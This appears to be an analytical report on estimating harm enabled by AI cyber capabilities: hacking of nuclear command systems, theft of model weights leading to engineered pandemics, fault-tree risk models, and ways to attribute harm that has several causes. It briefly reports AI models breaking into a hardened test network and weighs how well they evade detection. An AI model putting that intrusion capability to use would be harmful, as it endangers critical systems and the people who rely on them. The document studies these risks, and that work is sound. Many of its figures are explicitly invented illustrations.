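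A cyberattack could conceivably lead to the use of nuclear weapons. While Stuxnet was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, it sent the plant's operators false readings that looked normal. A state could hide a real attack in the same way, and Acton suggests that an attacker might try to blind an enemy's warning system just before striking its nuclear forces. States have less obvious reason to fake incoming missiles, because few governments would want a rival to believe it was under nuclear attack.

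People have a good record of recognising false warnings of nuclear attack. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would have been much larger. Russian leaders also held back in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off a warning. But there are only a handful of cases, and none happened during a direct confrontation on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, when officers would have expected an attack and might have been less inclined to doubt a warning.

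A false missile warning is exposed when no warheads arrive, but a suspicion that hackers are inside the command system can last for days, which is another reason to rank it above false warnings. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a 2018 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, includes false warnings among its main scenarios. Its first recommendation is that governments give leaders more time to decide.

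### A forged or unauthorised order

Launching someone else's missile is the hardest thing on the list. An intruder would need to reach a closed network, produce a valid order in the right format, get past codes that confirm who sent it, and either fool the crews or bypass them. Unal (2018), in *Cyber Armageddon*, thinks that any cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems would need extraordinary state-level capabilities, and that the attacker might have to get in through the supply chain or a design flaw. Lindsay (2019) writes that the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command "cannot be overstated". (Nothing published links the encryption weaknesses behind the NSA's December 2026 warning to launch codes.)

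Motive is a further obstacle. A state able to set off another country's nuclear weapons has no reason to, since it or its allies might be the target. Acton says that a nihilistic terrorist group might want to do so, but doubts it could get the skills. Andrew Futter, a British scholar of nuclear weapons, writes in *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) that attacks enabling a launch would mostly appeal to terrorists, while attacks disabling weapons would mostly appeal to states. In the University of Leicester's *New report finds nuclear weapons and related systems are increasingly vulnerable*, he says everyone has an interest in preventing attacks that cause a launch or explosion, as well as those that only worsen a crisis.

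The AI tests of 2026 suggest that AI lowers the barrier of skill more than the barrier of access. A terrorist group with a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could carry out far more skilled cyberattacks than before, but it would still have to find a way into a network whose equipment and codes it had never seen. A hacked contractor might provide one, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

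### Sabotage that nobody discovers

Gartzke and Lindsay think hidden sabotage is a greater threat to peace than attacks the victim notices, which usually get more emphasis. In their view, a victim that discovers an attack might conclude that its own position is weaker than it thought and back down.

They reason that a country can display its nuclear missiles because knowing about them doesn't help an enemy stop them, and this openness lets both sides judge who has more to lose. Cyber weapons work only while the target doesn't know about them. If country A has secretly disabled half of country B's missiles, it can't reveal this to make B give way, because B would look for the problem and repair it. B therefore keeps making threats as if its missiles worked, while A takes risks it would otherwise avoid because it thinks they don't, and neither yields because each expects the other to.

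The attacker is under pressure too, because B will eventually recover and A may have only one opportunity to strike while the sabotage lasts. Gartzke and Lindsay find a Cold War precedent in a secret American programme called CANOPY WING. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, it included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to send false commands.

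A cannot be confident that its attack will work, because it cannot rehearse it on B's real systems and B may have backups that A has never found. A sensible leader should not risk several cities on untested software. Acton also doubts that such an attack would work, but thinks that a state that has spent heavily on weapons for destroying an enemy's arsenal might persuade itself otherwise. The danger is probably greatest when a country with excellent hackers faces one with a small arsenal and poor defences. Gartzke and Lindsay mention that North Korea's command system may be easier to penetrate, but they describe these situations as rare and cyberwar in general as overhyped.

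### A model of war by false alarm

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability of inadvertent nuclear war, in which one country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to assess risks at nuclear power plants. The disaster is at the top, and the events that could cause it are below, joined by "and" where all of them must happen and by "or" where any one is enough.

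The calculation multiplies along the "and" branches and adds across the "or" branches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two serious false alarms happen a year, that one in a hundred reaches the president, and that presidents launch one time in three. The rate of war from this branch is then 2 × 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.7 percent a year. The full model adds branches for false alarms during a crisis and for a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. It assumes that false alarms occur at random, so if the yearly rate is x, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

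The preprint's model uses a range for most inputs, because they had no single best value, and was run 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. These are its results for the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches nuclear weapons by mistake.

| | If leaders might launch even in calm times | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
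| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The range in the first column spans a factor of 350, and the range in the second spans a factor of 5,000. Four inputs widen these ranges the most: how long leaders have to decide, how many alarms reach a threat assessment conference, whether the apparent attack comes from land or from a submarine, and how likely leaders are to launch when an alarm seems real. The chance of nuclear terrorism is very uncertain but matters little, because ordinary false alarms are much more common.

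The evidence on leaders' behaviour is especially limited. Barrett and colleagues knew of one alarm, the Norwegian rocket, that had led a leader to consider launching, and no launch followed. To estimate the probability of a launch in such cases, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for what happened. After one case with no launch, the average probability is one in three. That figure reflects the starting assumption more than evidence about how presidents behave, and they say the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious here.

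Other assumptions probably push the estimates in both directions. The alarm rates come from 1977 to 1983, and NORAD has not released newer ones. Barrett and colleagues treat Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones, and say that their estimates for the chance of a crisis and for nuclear terrorism are probably too high. But they also leave out many ways a war could start. A later model by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, covers 14 scenarios, including deliberate attack. History allows only a rough check. By 2012 there had been 37 years without such a war, which Barrett and colleagues calculate would count statistically against a best estimate above 8 percent a year. At a constant 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through those years would have been slightly less than even, so the mean looks high if luck played only a small part.

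The model has no branch for cyberattacks, but it shows where one would enter. An attacker could cause more false alarms, make a crisis more likely or, perhaps most easily, slow down the work of explaining an alarm. The model assumes that an alarm has a chance of e^(−w/y) of remaining unexplained when time runs out, where w is the time for a decision and y is the average time needed to explain an alarm. If leaders have ten minutes and an explanation takes two on average, that chance is about 0.7 percent. If an intruder doubled the average to four minutes by disrupting the operators' communications, it would rise to 8 percent, about twelve times as high. (The minutes are invented, and only alarms during a crisis count in this branch.)

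An enemy is most likely to hack warning systems during a crisis, when leaders are also most likely to believe a false alarm. A model that treats false alarms as independent of crises will therefore underestimate the risk from hacking, though nobody can yet say by how much.

The remedies in the model reduce the risk mainly by giving leaders more time. If both countries kept missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If both took their forces off alert half the time, it would fall by about half.

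### Modernisation and AI

Age has protected parts of the American command system. Until 2019 one part still used eight-inch floppy disks, which no hacker could reach over the internet. The United States is now replacing ageing warning satellites, communications and missiles with more digital equipment, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. New equipment can have better security built in and is easier to repair. It also has more software, suppliers and connections, and Unal and Lewis expected each new digital component to bring possible new ways to attack it. Futter prefers command systems that are simple and separate. Because modernisation is slow, old and new equipment will have to work together for years, and a weakness could easily arise where they connect.

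Military planners also want AI to help with warning and planning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could give commanders information faster but that a human must always make the decision. Since 2022, US policy has been to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

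These commitments would still allow an AI system to combine the sensor data and write the summary that officials read, which could save minutes. But in 1979 people exposed the false alarm by checking with the satellite and radar stations, and a system that presented a single confident assessment might discourage such checks. An intruder could then do more by corrupting that one system than by corrupting several sensors. The Federation of American Scientists recommended in its May 2026 report that systems close to nuclear decisions should have independent review, records of what the AI did, and tests of how people behave when they use it. It also warned that AI may shorten the time available to respond, and so work against the remedy that Barrett and colleagues and NTI both favour.

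In July 2025, about fifty experts met in Washington for the discussion behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). They broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental so far, but expected AI agents to make it harder to attribute attacks and control escalation. Since then, AI models have taken over AISI's hardened test network for a few hundred dollars an attempt. If break-ins become cheap, a state in a crisis will find more intruders in the networks around its nuclear forces, and a smaller share of them will be working for the opponent it suspects.

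In Irregular's tests, models improved greatly at breaking in but hardly at all at avoiding detection. That weakness helps a hospital or an AI company, because somebody may catch the intruder. In a crisis, a nuclear command network might be safer with no intruder at all, but an unnoticed spy would at least not frighten anyone. The risk of espionage being misread is therefore greatest when an AI agent is good at breaking in and easy to detect, although Gartzke and Lindsay would worry more about a stealthy one.

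AI could also help defenders by finding flaws before an enemy does and by analysing captured malware in minutes instead of days. Faster analysis might show a government that an intruder was only spying before the government had to act, which would shorten the period of uncertainty that Acton considers dangerous. But investigators would still have to fix the flaw the intruder used and convince a president who may have 11 minutes that their analysis is right.

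## How is enabled harm calculated, and how large can it be?

Enabled harm is the severity of each outcome a cyber capability could affect, multiplied by the change in that outcome's probability and added up across all the outcomes. With inputs that look reasonable, the total can be many times the direct damage or a fraction of it. It depends mostly on a few tiny probabilities that nobody has measured.

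### The formula

In symbols,

added harm = Σ Sᵢ × (Pᵢ with the capability − Pᵢ without it)

where Sᵢ is the severity of outcome i, here in deaths, and Pᵢ is its probability in a given year. The sum covers everything from a hospital shutdown to a nuclear war. The subtraction matters because pandemics and nuclear wars can happen without hackers. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent a year anyway, and a cyber capability raised it to 1.001 percent, only the extra 0.001 points would count.

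"Without the capability" can mean a world where no AI system can hack, or a world without one company's newest model. A company deciding whether to release a model should use the second comparison, which gives a smaller estimate of enabled harm if attackers already have other good models.

The sum splits into a direct term and one term for each enabling route:

added harm = direct damage + weight theft + laboratory intrusion + nuclear interference

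Each enabling term describes a chain of steps, and its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows if they do. It also tells assessors to record an interaction between two risks as a new scenario, so they would list a pandemic made possible by a stolen model separately.

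The theft term needs some algebra. Suppose a group has a chance m of attempting a biological attack in a given year. The attempt succeeds with probability s₁ if the group has a stolen model and s₀ if it doesn't. If the chance that it has the model is p, its chance of a successful attack is m × (p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀). When better hacking raises p from p₀ to p₁, that chance rises by

(p₁ − p₀) × m × (s₁ − s₀)

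The group might have succeeded without the model, so only the improvement in its chances counts. If it would never have tried without the model, all of s₁ counts and the term is larger.

If AI improves two steps of the same chain, multiplying the two improvements gives too small an answer. Suppose it raises the chance of getting into a laboratory's network from 10 to 20 percent, and the chance of then disabling the alarms from 10 to 20 percent. The chance of doing both rises from 1 to 4 percent, a gain of 3 points, but multiplying the two ten-point gains gives only 1. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, similarly warn that a capability can look tolerable alone and become worrying in combination with another. (This is a different Barrett from the one who modelled nuclear war by false alarm.)

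### A worked example

Every input in this example is invented. The purpose is to show how the calculation works and which numbers matter most.

| Term | Calculation | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Direct damage | 1% × 1,000 deaths | 10 |
| Weight theft | 4 points × 0.5% × 2 points × 10 million deaths = 40, of which a third counts | 13 |
| Laboratory intrusion | 0.1% × 0.05% × 10 million deaths | 5 |
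| Nuclear interference | 0.1% × 0.01% × 100 million deaths | 10 |
| Total | | 38 |

For direct damage, AI adds a 1 percent chance each year of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people, perhaps by shutting down many hospitals at once.

The estimate for weight theft assumes that AI adds 4 percentage points to the chance that somebody steals a leading model in a given year. A stolen model has a 0.5 percent chance of reaching a group that tries to start a pandemic that year, and having it adds 2 percentage points to the group's chance of success. If a pandemic kills 10 million people, that gives 40 expected deaths a year. But if open-weight models catch up after four months, the stolen copy gives an advantage for only a third of the year, which cuts the figure to about 13. Even this may be too high, because developing a biological weapon would probably take longer than four months.

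For laboratory intrusion, AI adds a 0.1 percent chance of a serious break-in, and 0.05 percent of such break-ins lead to a pandemic. For nuclear interference, AI adds a 0.1 percent chance that a government finds an intruder in its nuclear networks during a crisis. One such discovery in 10,000 leads to a nuclear war that kills 100 million people.

A score that counted only direct damage would miss about 74 percent of the expected harm. However, the combined probability of the three catastrophes is only about one in 500,000 a year, so the enabled harm would be zero in almost every year. A government that checked the formula against its own records would find only direct damage.

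### How easily the answer changes

| Change to the example | Total expected deaths a year | Direct damage as a share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 26% |
| Open models never catch up | 65 | 15% |
| Nuclear term ten times as large | 128 | 8% |
| All three enabled terms one-tenth as large | 13 | 78% |
| Nuclear war kills 5 billion, not 100 million | 528 | 2% |

A tenfold change is modest for numbers like these. The 90 percent ranges in the nuclear fault tree by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler spanned factors of 350 and 5,000, even though it dealt with false alarms, for which some records exist. Someone could make direct damage either dominant or negligible without choosing an input that looks absurd.

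The invented nuclear input, an added chance of one in ten million a year, may well be too low. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's median estimate of the chance of an inadvertent launch by the United States or Russia was 0.9 percent a year, if leaders might launch even in calm times. If AI hacking raised that chance by a thousandth of its value, and each resulting war killed 100 million people, the nuclear term would be 900 deaths a year. The median may be too high, but a reader who accepts it should find a nuclear term of 10 deaths a year surprisingly small.

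### A published estimate for the biological step

Righetti (2025), who works at the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, did a similar calculation in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He drew his inputs from case studies, forecasts and interviews. His model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make the virus, the share who would avoid being caught or stopped first, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and by the number of deaths.

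He considers an AI system that lets an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

These figures would greatly increase the theft term in the worked example. If a stolen model made that much help available to everyone, 4 extra points of theft probability would add 4 percent of 12,000, or 480 expected deaths a year. Counting only the first four months gives 160, twelve times the invented figure. Direct damage would then be about 5 percent of the total.

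That estimate is high for theft because a thief might keep the model or share it with only a few people. It also assumes a large gain in laboratory skill, which Hong and colleagues did not find among beginners using mid-2025 models.

Righetti's 90 percent range for expected deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median was 8,000, which would halve his estimate of the increase. Their agreement with Righetti is somewhat reassuring, but they had all read the same report before answering.

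### Why attack tests cannot supply the small probabilities

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network in all 12 attempts. Because it succeeded so often, those 12 attempts alone are enough to say with 95 percent confidence that its true success rate on that network was at least 78 percent.

The probabilities that matter most in the worked example are tiny, and tests are far worse at measuring tiny probabilities than larger ones. If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 intrusions leads to a nuclear launch would therefore require observing about 30,000 intrusions into real nuclear networks during crises, with no launch, an experiment that researchers could not and should not run.

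Running more tests wouldn't help either, because they measure whether a model can get into a network. The missing numbers are how often a frightened president launches nuclear weapons afterwards, and how often a stolen model reaches someone who wants to start a pandemic. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities should measure how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, not just whether the model can do the task. This would make tests more useful for the early steps on such a path, but the later steps depend on people who can't be put in a test.

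The historical record puts only loose limits on these risks. Eighty years without a nuclear war is consistent with a risk of up to about 4 percent a year, which is hundreds of thousands of times the increase assumed in the worked example. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks also gives an upper bound on the risk of such attacks, but the bound is too loose to determine the size of a small increase.

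A very small calculated probability also has to allow for mistakes in the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated its probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

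where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The true figure is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Flaws are common enough to take this seriously. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and not every serious error leads to a retraction.

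In the worked example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the reasoning behind the nuclear term is badly wrong, and that if it is, the added risk is one in 10,000 a year. With these invented numbers, the nuclear term rises from 10 deaths to about 110, and almost all of the new total comes from the possibility of error.

One objection is that an error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but reply that an estimate very close to zero has almost no room to fall. Their reply is weaker for the harm a cyber capability adds, because a change in probability can be negative. If the reasoning is wrong, AI might be making nuclear networks safer by helping defenders. Allowing for error should therefore widen the range in both directions, and raise the central estimate only if there is some reason to think the paths it leaves out mostly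 lead to harm.

### When one step makes the next more likely

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer even when the steps are related, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Using averages instead is a mistake. Suppose a country is in crisis a tenth of the time. During a crisis it has a 10 percent chance of finding an intruder in its nuclear networks, and a 10 percent chance of launching if it does. In calm times both chances are zero. Averaged over all times, each chance is 1 percent, and multiplying them gives 0.01 percent. The true chance is a tenth of a tenth of a tenth, or 0.1 percent, ten times higher.

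Nuclear risk probably has this structure, because a crisis gives states more reason to spy and leaders more reason to assume the worst. Weight theft probably works the other way, because the groups most able to steal a model are mostly states with little interest in a pandemic. The average willingness to attack among all groups that might want a model would therefore be too high an estimate for the likely thieves.

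Murray and colleagues recommend modelling a shared cause as a separate factor that affects several steps. In the nuclear case, this would mean estimating one risk for crises and another for calm periods. They acknowledge that their method leaves out some links. For example, more people may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but their models treat the number of attackers and the chance of success separately.

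Errors in the estimates can also be related. Someone who overestimates one step because they are generally pessimistic about AI will probably overestimate the others. If they overestimate each of three steps threefold, the product is 27 times too high. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the inputs for each simulated result from the same expert. Mixing experts' figures would let high and low guesses cancel out, making the final range too narrow.

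### What AI does for the defender

The formula compares a world with the capability to one without it, and in the world with it, defenders have it too. If AI helps a developer find and fix weaknesses faster than thieves can use them, the chance of theft falls and the term becomes negative.

Suppose better hacking tools add 4 points to the chance of theft, but defensive use of the same AI removes 5. The net change is minus 1 point, so if nothing else changes, the theft term falls from 13 to about minus 3. The total drops from 38 to 22 expected deaths a year, and the share from direct damage rises to 46 percent. If defensive use also changed the laboratory and nuclear terms to minus 5 and minus 10, the total would be about minus 8. AI would still cause 10 deaths a year through direct damage, but would prevent about 18 through the other routes. Percentage shares are meaningless when the total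 is negative, so it is better to report the terms separately.

The sign could easily differ between targets. It is more likely to be negative for an AI company that patches quickly than for a laboratory that takes months to update an instrument. For the same reason, the sign may change over time, with more harm before slower organisations catch up.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify AI's contribution to cyber risk, but it covers only the direct term. It contains nine models, each of one kind of attacker going after one kind of target. It uses the method from the companion paper and sorts attackers into RAND's five categories. Murray and Quarks work at SaferAI, which specialises in managing AI risk.

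| Attacker category | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (amateurs) | Invoice fraud | Small and medium firms, regional banks |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion | Clinics, law firms and similar organisations |
| 2 | Stealing login details to sell | Small and medium firms |
| 3 | Overloading online services | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| 3 | Ransomware | Small and medium firms |
| 3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
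| 4 | Power cut | Regional electricity company |
| 4 | Power cut | Large electricity company |
| 5 (top state operations) | Espionage | Major defence contractor |

In each model, the expected yearly loss is the number of attackers, times attempts per attacker, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, with the steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The researchers first estimated a baseline with no useful AI, mostly from records from before criminals widely used AI. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task in one of two public tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

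No data link a test score to the number of successful crimes, so the estimates are judgements. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Over weeks or months, each estimated about 50 quantities for one model, which covers ransomware against small and medium firms. They gave figures and ranges, discussed them in a workshop run by superforecasters, then revised them. For the other eight models, the researchers had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

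With the best AI of October 2025, seven of the nine models showed more expected damage than the baseline, and the increase was largest for invoice fraud. With an AI that could solve all the tasks in both tests, expected damage was higher again. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor drove the increase across all the models, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. There was no clear sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move from small firms to larger, better-defended ones, and the evidence for electricity companies was mixed. (To compare the factors, the researchers took the logarithm of each one's increase, so that a factor that quadrupled got twice the credit of one that doubled.)

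Expected damage fell in the other two models, which cover espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts attributed this partly to unreliable AI tools, which could slow down or mislead a skilled attacker. The researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where they thought AI made little difference. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders top spies.

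On the one model that both human and simulated experts estimated, their probabilities were close, with an average gap of under 6 percent. But the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the human experts predicted much larger increases in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. One human expert, however, gave a figure for the AI-assisted case that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. If the humans are nearer the truth, the other eight models probably understate what AI adds. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

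The results also describe AI that is now out of date. The researchers estimate that the best model of October 2025 solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempted. AISI's tests a year later suggest that the setting in which AI solves every task is probably more relevant now. The researchers also left defenders' responses out of their models because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, so the models subtract nothing for defence.

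None of the nine models includes enabled harm. They count economic damage in US dollars, a measure Murray and colleagues say they chose for simplicity, while acknowledging that attacks on infrastructure can kill. The model of stolen login details comes closest, because it includes a rough estimate of the cost of later ransomware attacks that use those details. But those are also cyberattacks. The espionage model describes the theft of missile and aircraft designs, but its summary doesn't cover what happens after the theft.

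The researchers favoured attacks that were already common and removed ones that seemed unrealistic, which is sensible for a study of everyday cybercrime. But this method almost inevitably excludes a pandemic or nuclear war caused by hackers, however large the expected harm, because neither has ever happened.

Their main measure would also be awkward for such events. It is the ratio of damage with AI to damage without it, which is undefined when the damage without AI is zero. They discuss such a case, in which amateurs use AI to attack the equipment that processes uranium. No amateur does this today, so the researchers would have to choose an absolute number of attacks instead of scaling up a current one.

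Murray and colleagues think the damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. The ranges their experts gave for the average tend to miss such events, and the researchers recommend modelling the extremes separately. In the worked example, extreme events account for three-quarters of the total.

Murray and colleagues suggest extending their work by chaining models together, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Their example is linking stolen login details to ransomware, but the same approach could connect the theft of an AI model to Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk. A tenth model could cover a state group breaking into an AI company, with a probability for each step, much as the espionage model does for a defence contractor. Righetti's model already covers what people might do with an AI system that teaches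 them to make a virus. Neither model covers the probability that a stolen copy gets from the thief to those people, and the worked example includes that step in its invented 0.5 percent.

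## When two causes are both needed, which one is charged with the harm?

When a harm needs two causes, it is accurate to charge each with most of it, but not to add the charges together. Suppose thieves steal an AI model and a terrorist group uses the copy to start a pandemic. A biosecurity team could count the deaths under biology, because the group needed the model's information about viruses. A cybersecurity team could count them under cyber, because the group needed the break-in to get the model. The team that guards the weights could count them under model security. Each entry is defensible, but a government that adds the three entries together counts every death three times.

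The right number depends on how it will be used. A total should count each event once. Someone choosing what to fix needs to know how much harm each fix would prevent, even though those amounts overlap. People dividing responsibility need shares that add up to the whole.

### A pandemic risk with two causes

The figures below are invented. They could stand for thousands of expected deaths a year from engineered pandemics.

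| AI cyber capability | The model's biological capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 |

Cyber capability alone adds no risk, because a stolen model that knows no biology doesn't help anyone make a virus. Biological capability alone adds 1, because a few people would get past the developer's safeguards. With both, the risk is 10.

Removing cyber capability would cut the risk from 10 to 2, and removing biological capability would cut it from 10 to 1. The attributable fraction is the share of a risk that would vanish if one cause were removed, so it is 80 percent for cyber and 90 percent for biology. The two add up to 170 percent because eight of the ten units of risk need both causes and are counted in both figures. The formula for added harm has the same property, since it also charges a capability with all the harm that would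 disappear without it.

Another approach is to add the causes one at a time, though each cause's share can then depend on the order. If biology comes first, it adds 1 and cyber then adds 8. If cyber comes first, it adds nothing and biology then adds 9. Either way, the parts add up to 9, which is the excess over the risk of 1 that exists without either cause. Mason and Tu (2008) propose a method of this kind for diseases with several causes in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*.

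The Shapley value removes the need to choose an order by averaging over all of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Cyber gets the average of 0 and 8, which is 4, and biology gets the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. The shares add up to 9. For any number of causes, the formula is

share of cause i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [risk with S and i − risk with S]

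where S is a set of the other causes, s is the number of causes in it, and n is the number of causes altogether. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i. With two causes it is always one half.

### Adding up the total

Statistical offices usually avoid double counting by assigning each death to one cause. *The Expanding Burden of Elevated Blood Pressure in China* calls this categorical attribution and points out that most diseases have several causes. The rule produces a correct total, but it can hide a cause completely if the deaths it contributed to are all assigned to other causes.

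One natural rule charges the harm to the last thing that went wrong. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) discusses this rule for machines made of many parts. The rule charges a part only when that part's failure is the final one that brings the machine down, so a part that always fails earlier scores zero. A thief has to steal a model before anyone can use the copy in a laboratory, so the last step in this route is always biological. The rule would therefore charge nothing to cyber, however many pandemics began with a theft.

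A better solution is to give the combination its own row. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights for the sets of causes that together produce a disease, and these weights add up to 100 percent. With the invented figures, this approach puts 1 under neither cause, 0 under cyber alone, 1 under biology alone and 8 under both, for a total of 10. This makes it clear that most of the risk needs both causes. However, the number of rows doubles with each new cause, so ten causes would need 1,024 rows.

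Epidemiologists have long seen people add up fractions that overlap. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, with 30 percent for tobacco, 35 percent for diet and smaller figures for other causes. Their best estimates added up to 97 percent, so they looked like a complete list of shares. Doll and Peto had warned readers not to add the numbers, but many did. When Peto published a new version in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained that the known figures added up to about 100 only by coincidence.

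Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, argues against forcing causes to add up to 100 percent. One example is phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that causes intellectual disability. It requires both a faulty gene and a substance found in ordinary food, so it is 100 percent genetic and 100 percent environmental. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a continuing debate about whether the fractions attributed to different causes may total more than 100 percent. Rowe, Powell and Flanders (2004) are among those who accept such totals, because several risk factors can contribute to the same case.

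Some overcounting is a mistake, though. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20 percent of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, another 30 percent have one that triples it, and nobody has both. Applying the standard formula to each exposure separately gives fractions of 16.7 and 37.5 percent, or about 54 percent together, but the two exposures cause only 44 percent of the cancers. No cancer in this example has two causes. The sum is too high because each calculation divides by a total that leaves out the cancers caused by the other exposure. Dividing by the full total gives 11 and 33 percent, which add up to the correct 44 percent. A cyber team would overstate its share in the same way if it left the biological risk out of the total.

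The Global Burden of Disease studies estimate how much illness and death each risk factor causes around the world, and many of those risk factors overlap. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment of 84 behavioural, environmental and occupational, and metabolic risks*, the 2016 edition, includes a separate estimate for all the risk factors combined, so readers don't have to add rows to get the total. The studies also place closely related risks inside one another, such as smoking inside tobacco use. By the same logic, model security belongs inside cyber when the danger is a hacker, and a table that lists both should not add them.

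Some risks act through others. A salty diet, for example, kills people partly by raising their blood pressure, so salt and blood pressure share some deaths. *Population health outcomes in Nigeria compared with other west African countries, 1998–2019* reports that the 2019 edition corrected for this where it combined risk factors. Theft of an AI model's weights also acts through another risk, because it causes a pandemic only by giving someone biological help.

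### Choosing what to fix

A government that can fund only one safeguard should compare how much harm each would prevent. In the example, the amounts are 8 and 9, and it doesn't matter that they add up to more than the whole risk. Shapley shares would mislead here. Suppose a security programme would stop all the thefts at a cost equivalent to 6 units of harm. It would prevent 8 units, so it is worth buying, but a government that relied on cyber's Shapley share of 4 would reject it.

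The removal figures are correct only for whichever capability is removed first. Removing cyber capability first lowers the risk by 8, to 2, so removing biological capability as well would lower it by only 1 more. If biological capability is removed first, removing cyber capability afterwards doesn't lower the risk any further. A government that approved both programmes would therefore lower the risk by 9 in total, not by 8 plus 9.

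Nobody can remove AI's cyber capability, either. The paper on blood pressure in China lists several alternatives that researchers can compare the present with, including the lowest theoretically possible risk and the lowest feasible risk. *Global, regional, and national burden of oral cancer from 1990 to 2021* explains that the Global Burden of Disease uses the theoretical minimum. This is suitable for showing how much a risk factor matters, but any real policy will usually save less. If better security stopped only a quarter of the thefts, it would save about 2 of the 8 units.

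The 2015 edition of *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment of 79 behavioural, environmental and occupational, and metabolic risks* distinguishes attributable burden, the present illness that would not exist if people's past exposure had been different, from avoidable burden, the future illness that a change now could prevent. Likewise, a model whose weights have already been stolen adds to the attributable risk, but it adds nothing to the risk that better security could avoid, because better security would not recover the weights.

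Nuclear engineers have scored safeguards this way for decades. A nuclear plant has so many backups that one failure rarely causes an accident, which makes it hard to say how much any single part matters. A standard score, the Fussell-Vesely measure, is roughly the chance that a part's failure contributed to an accident, given that an accident happened. If an accident requires two parts to fail, it counts in full toward both parts' scores, so the scores can add up to more than 100 percent.

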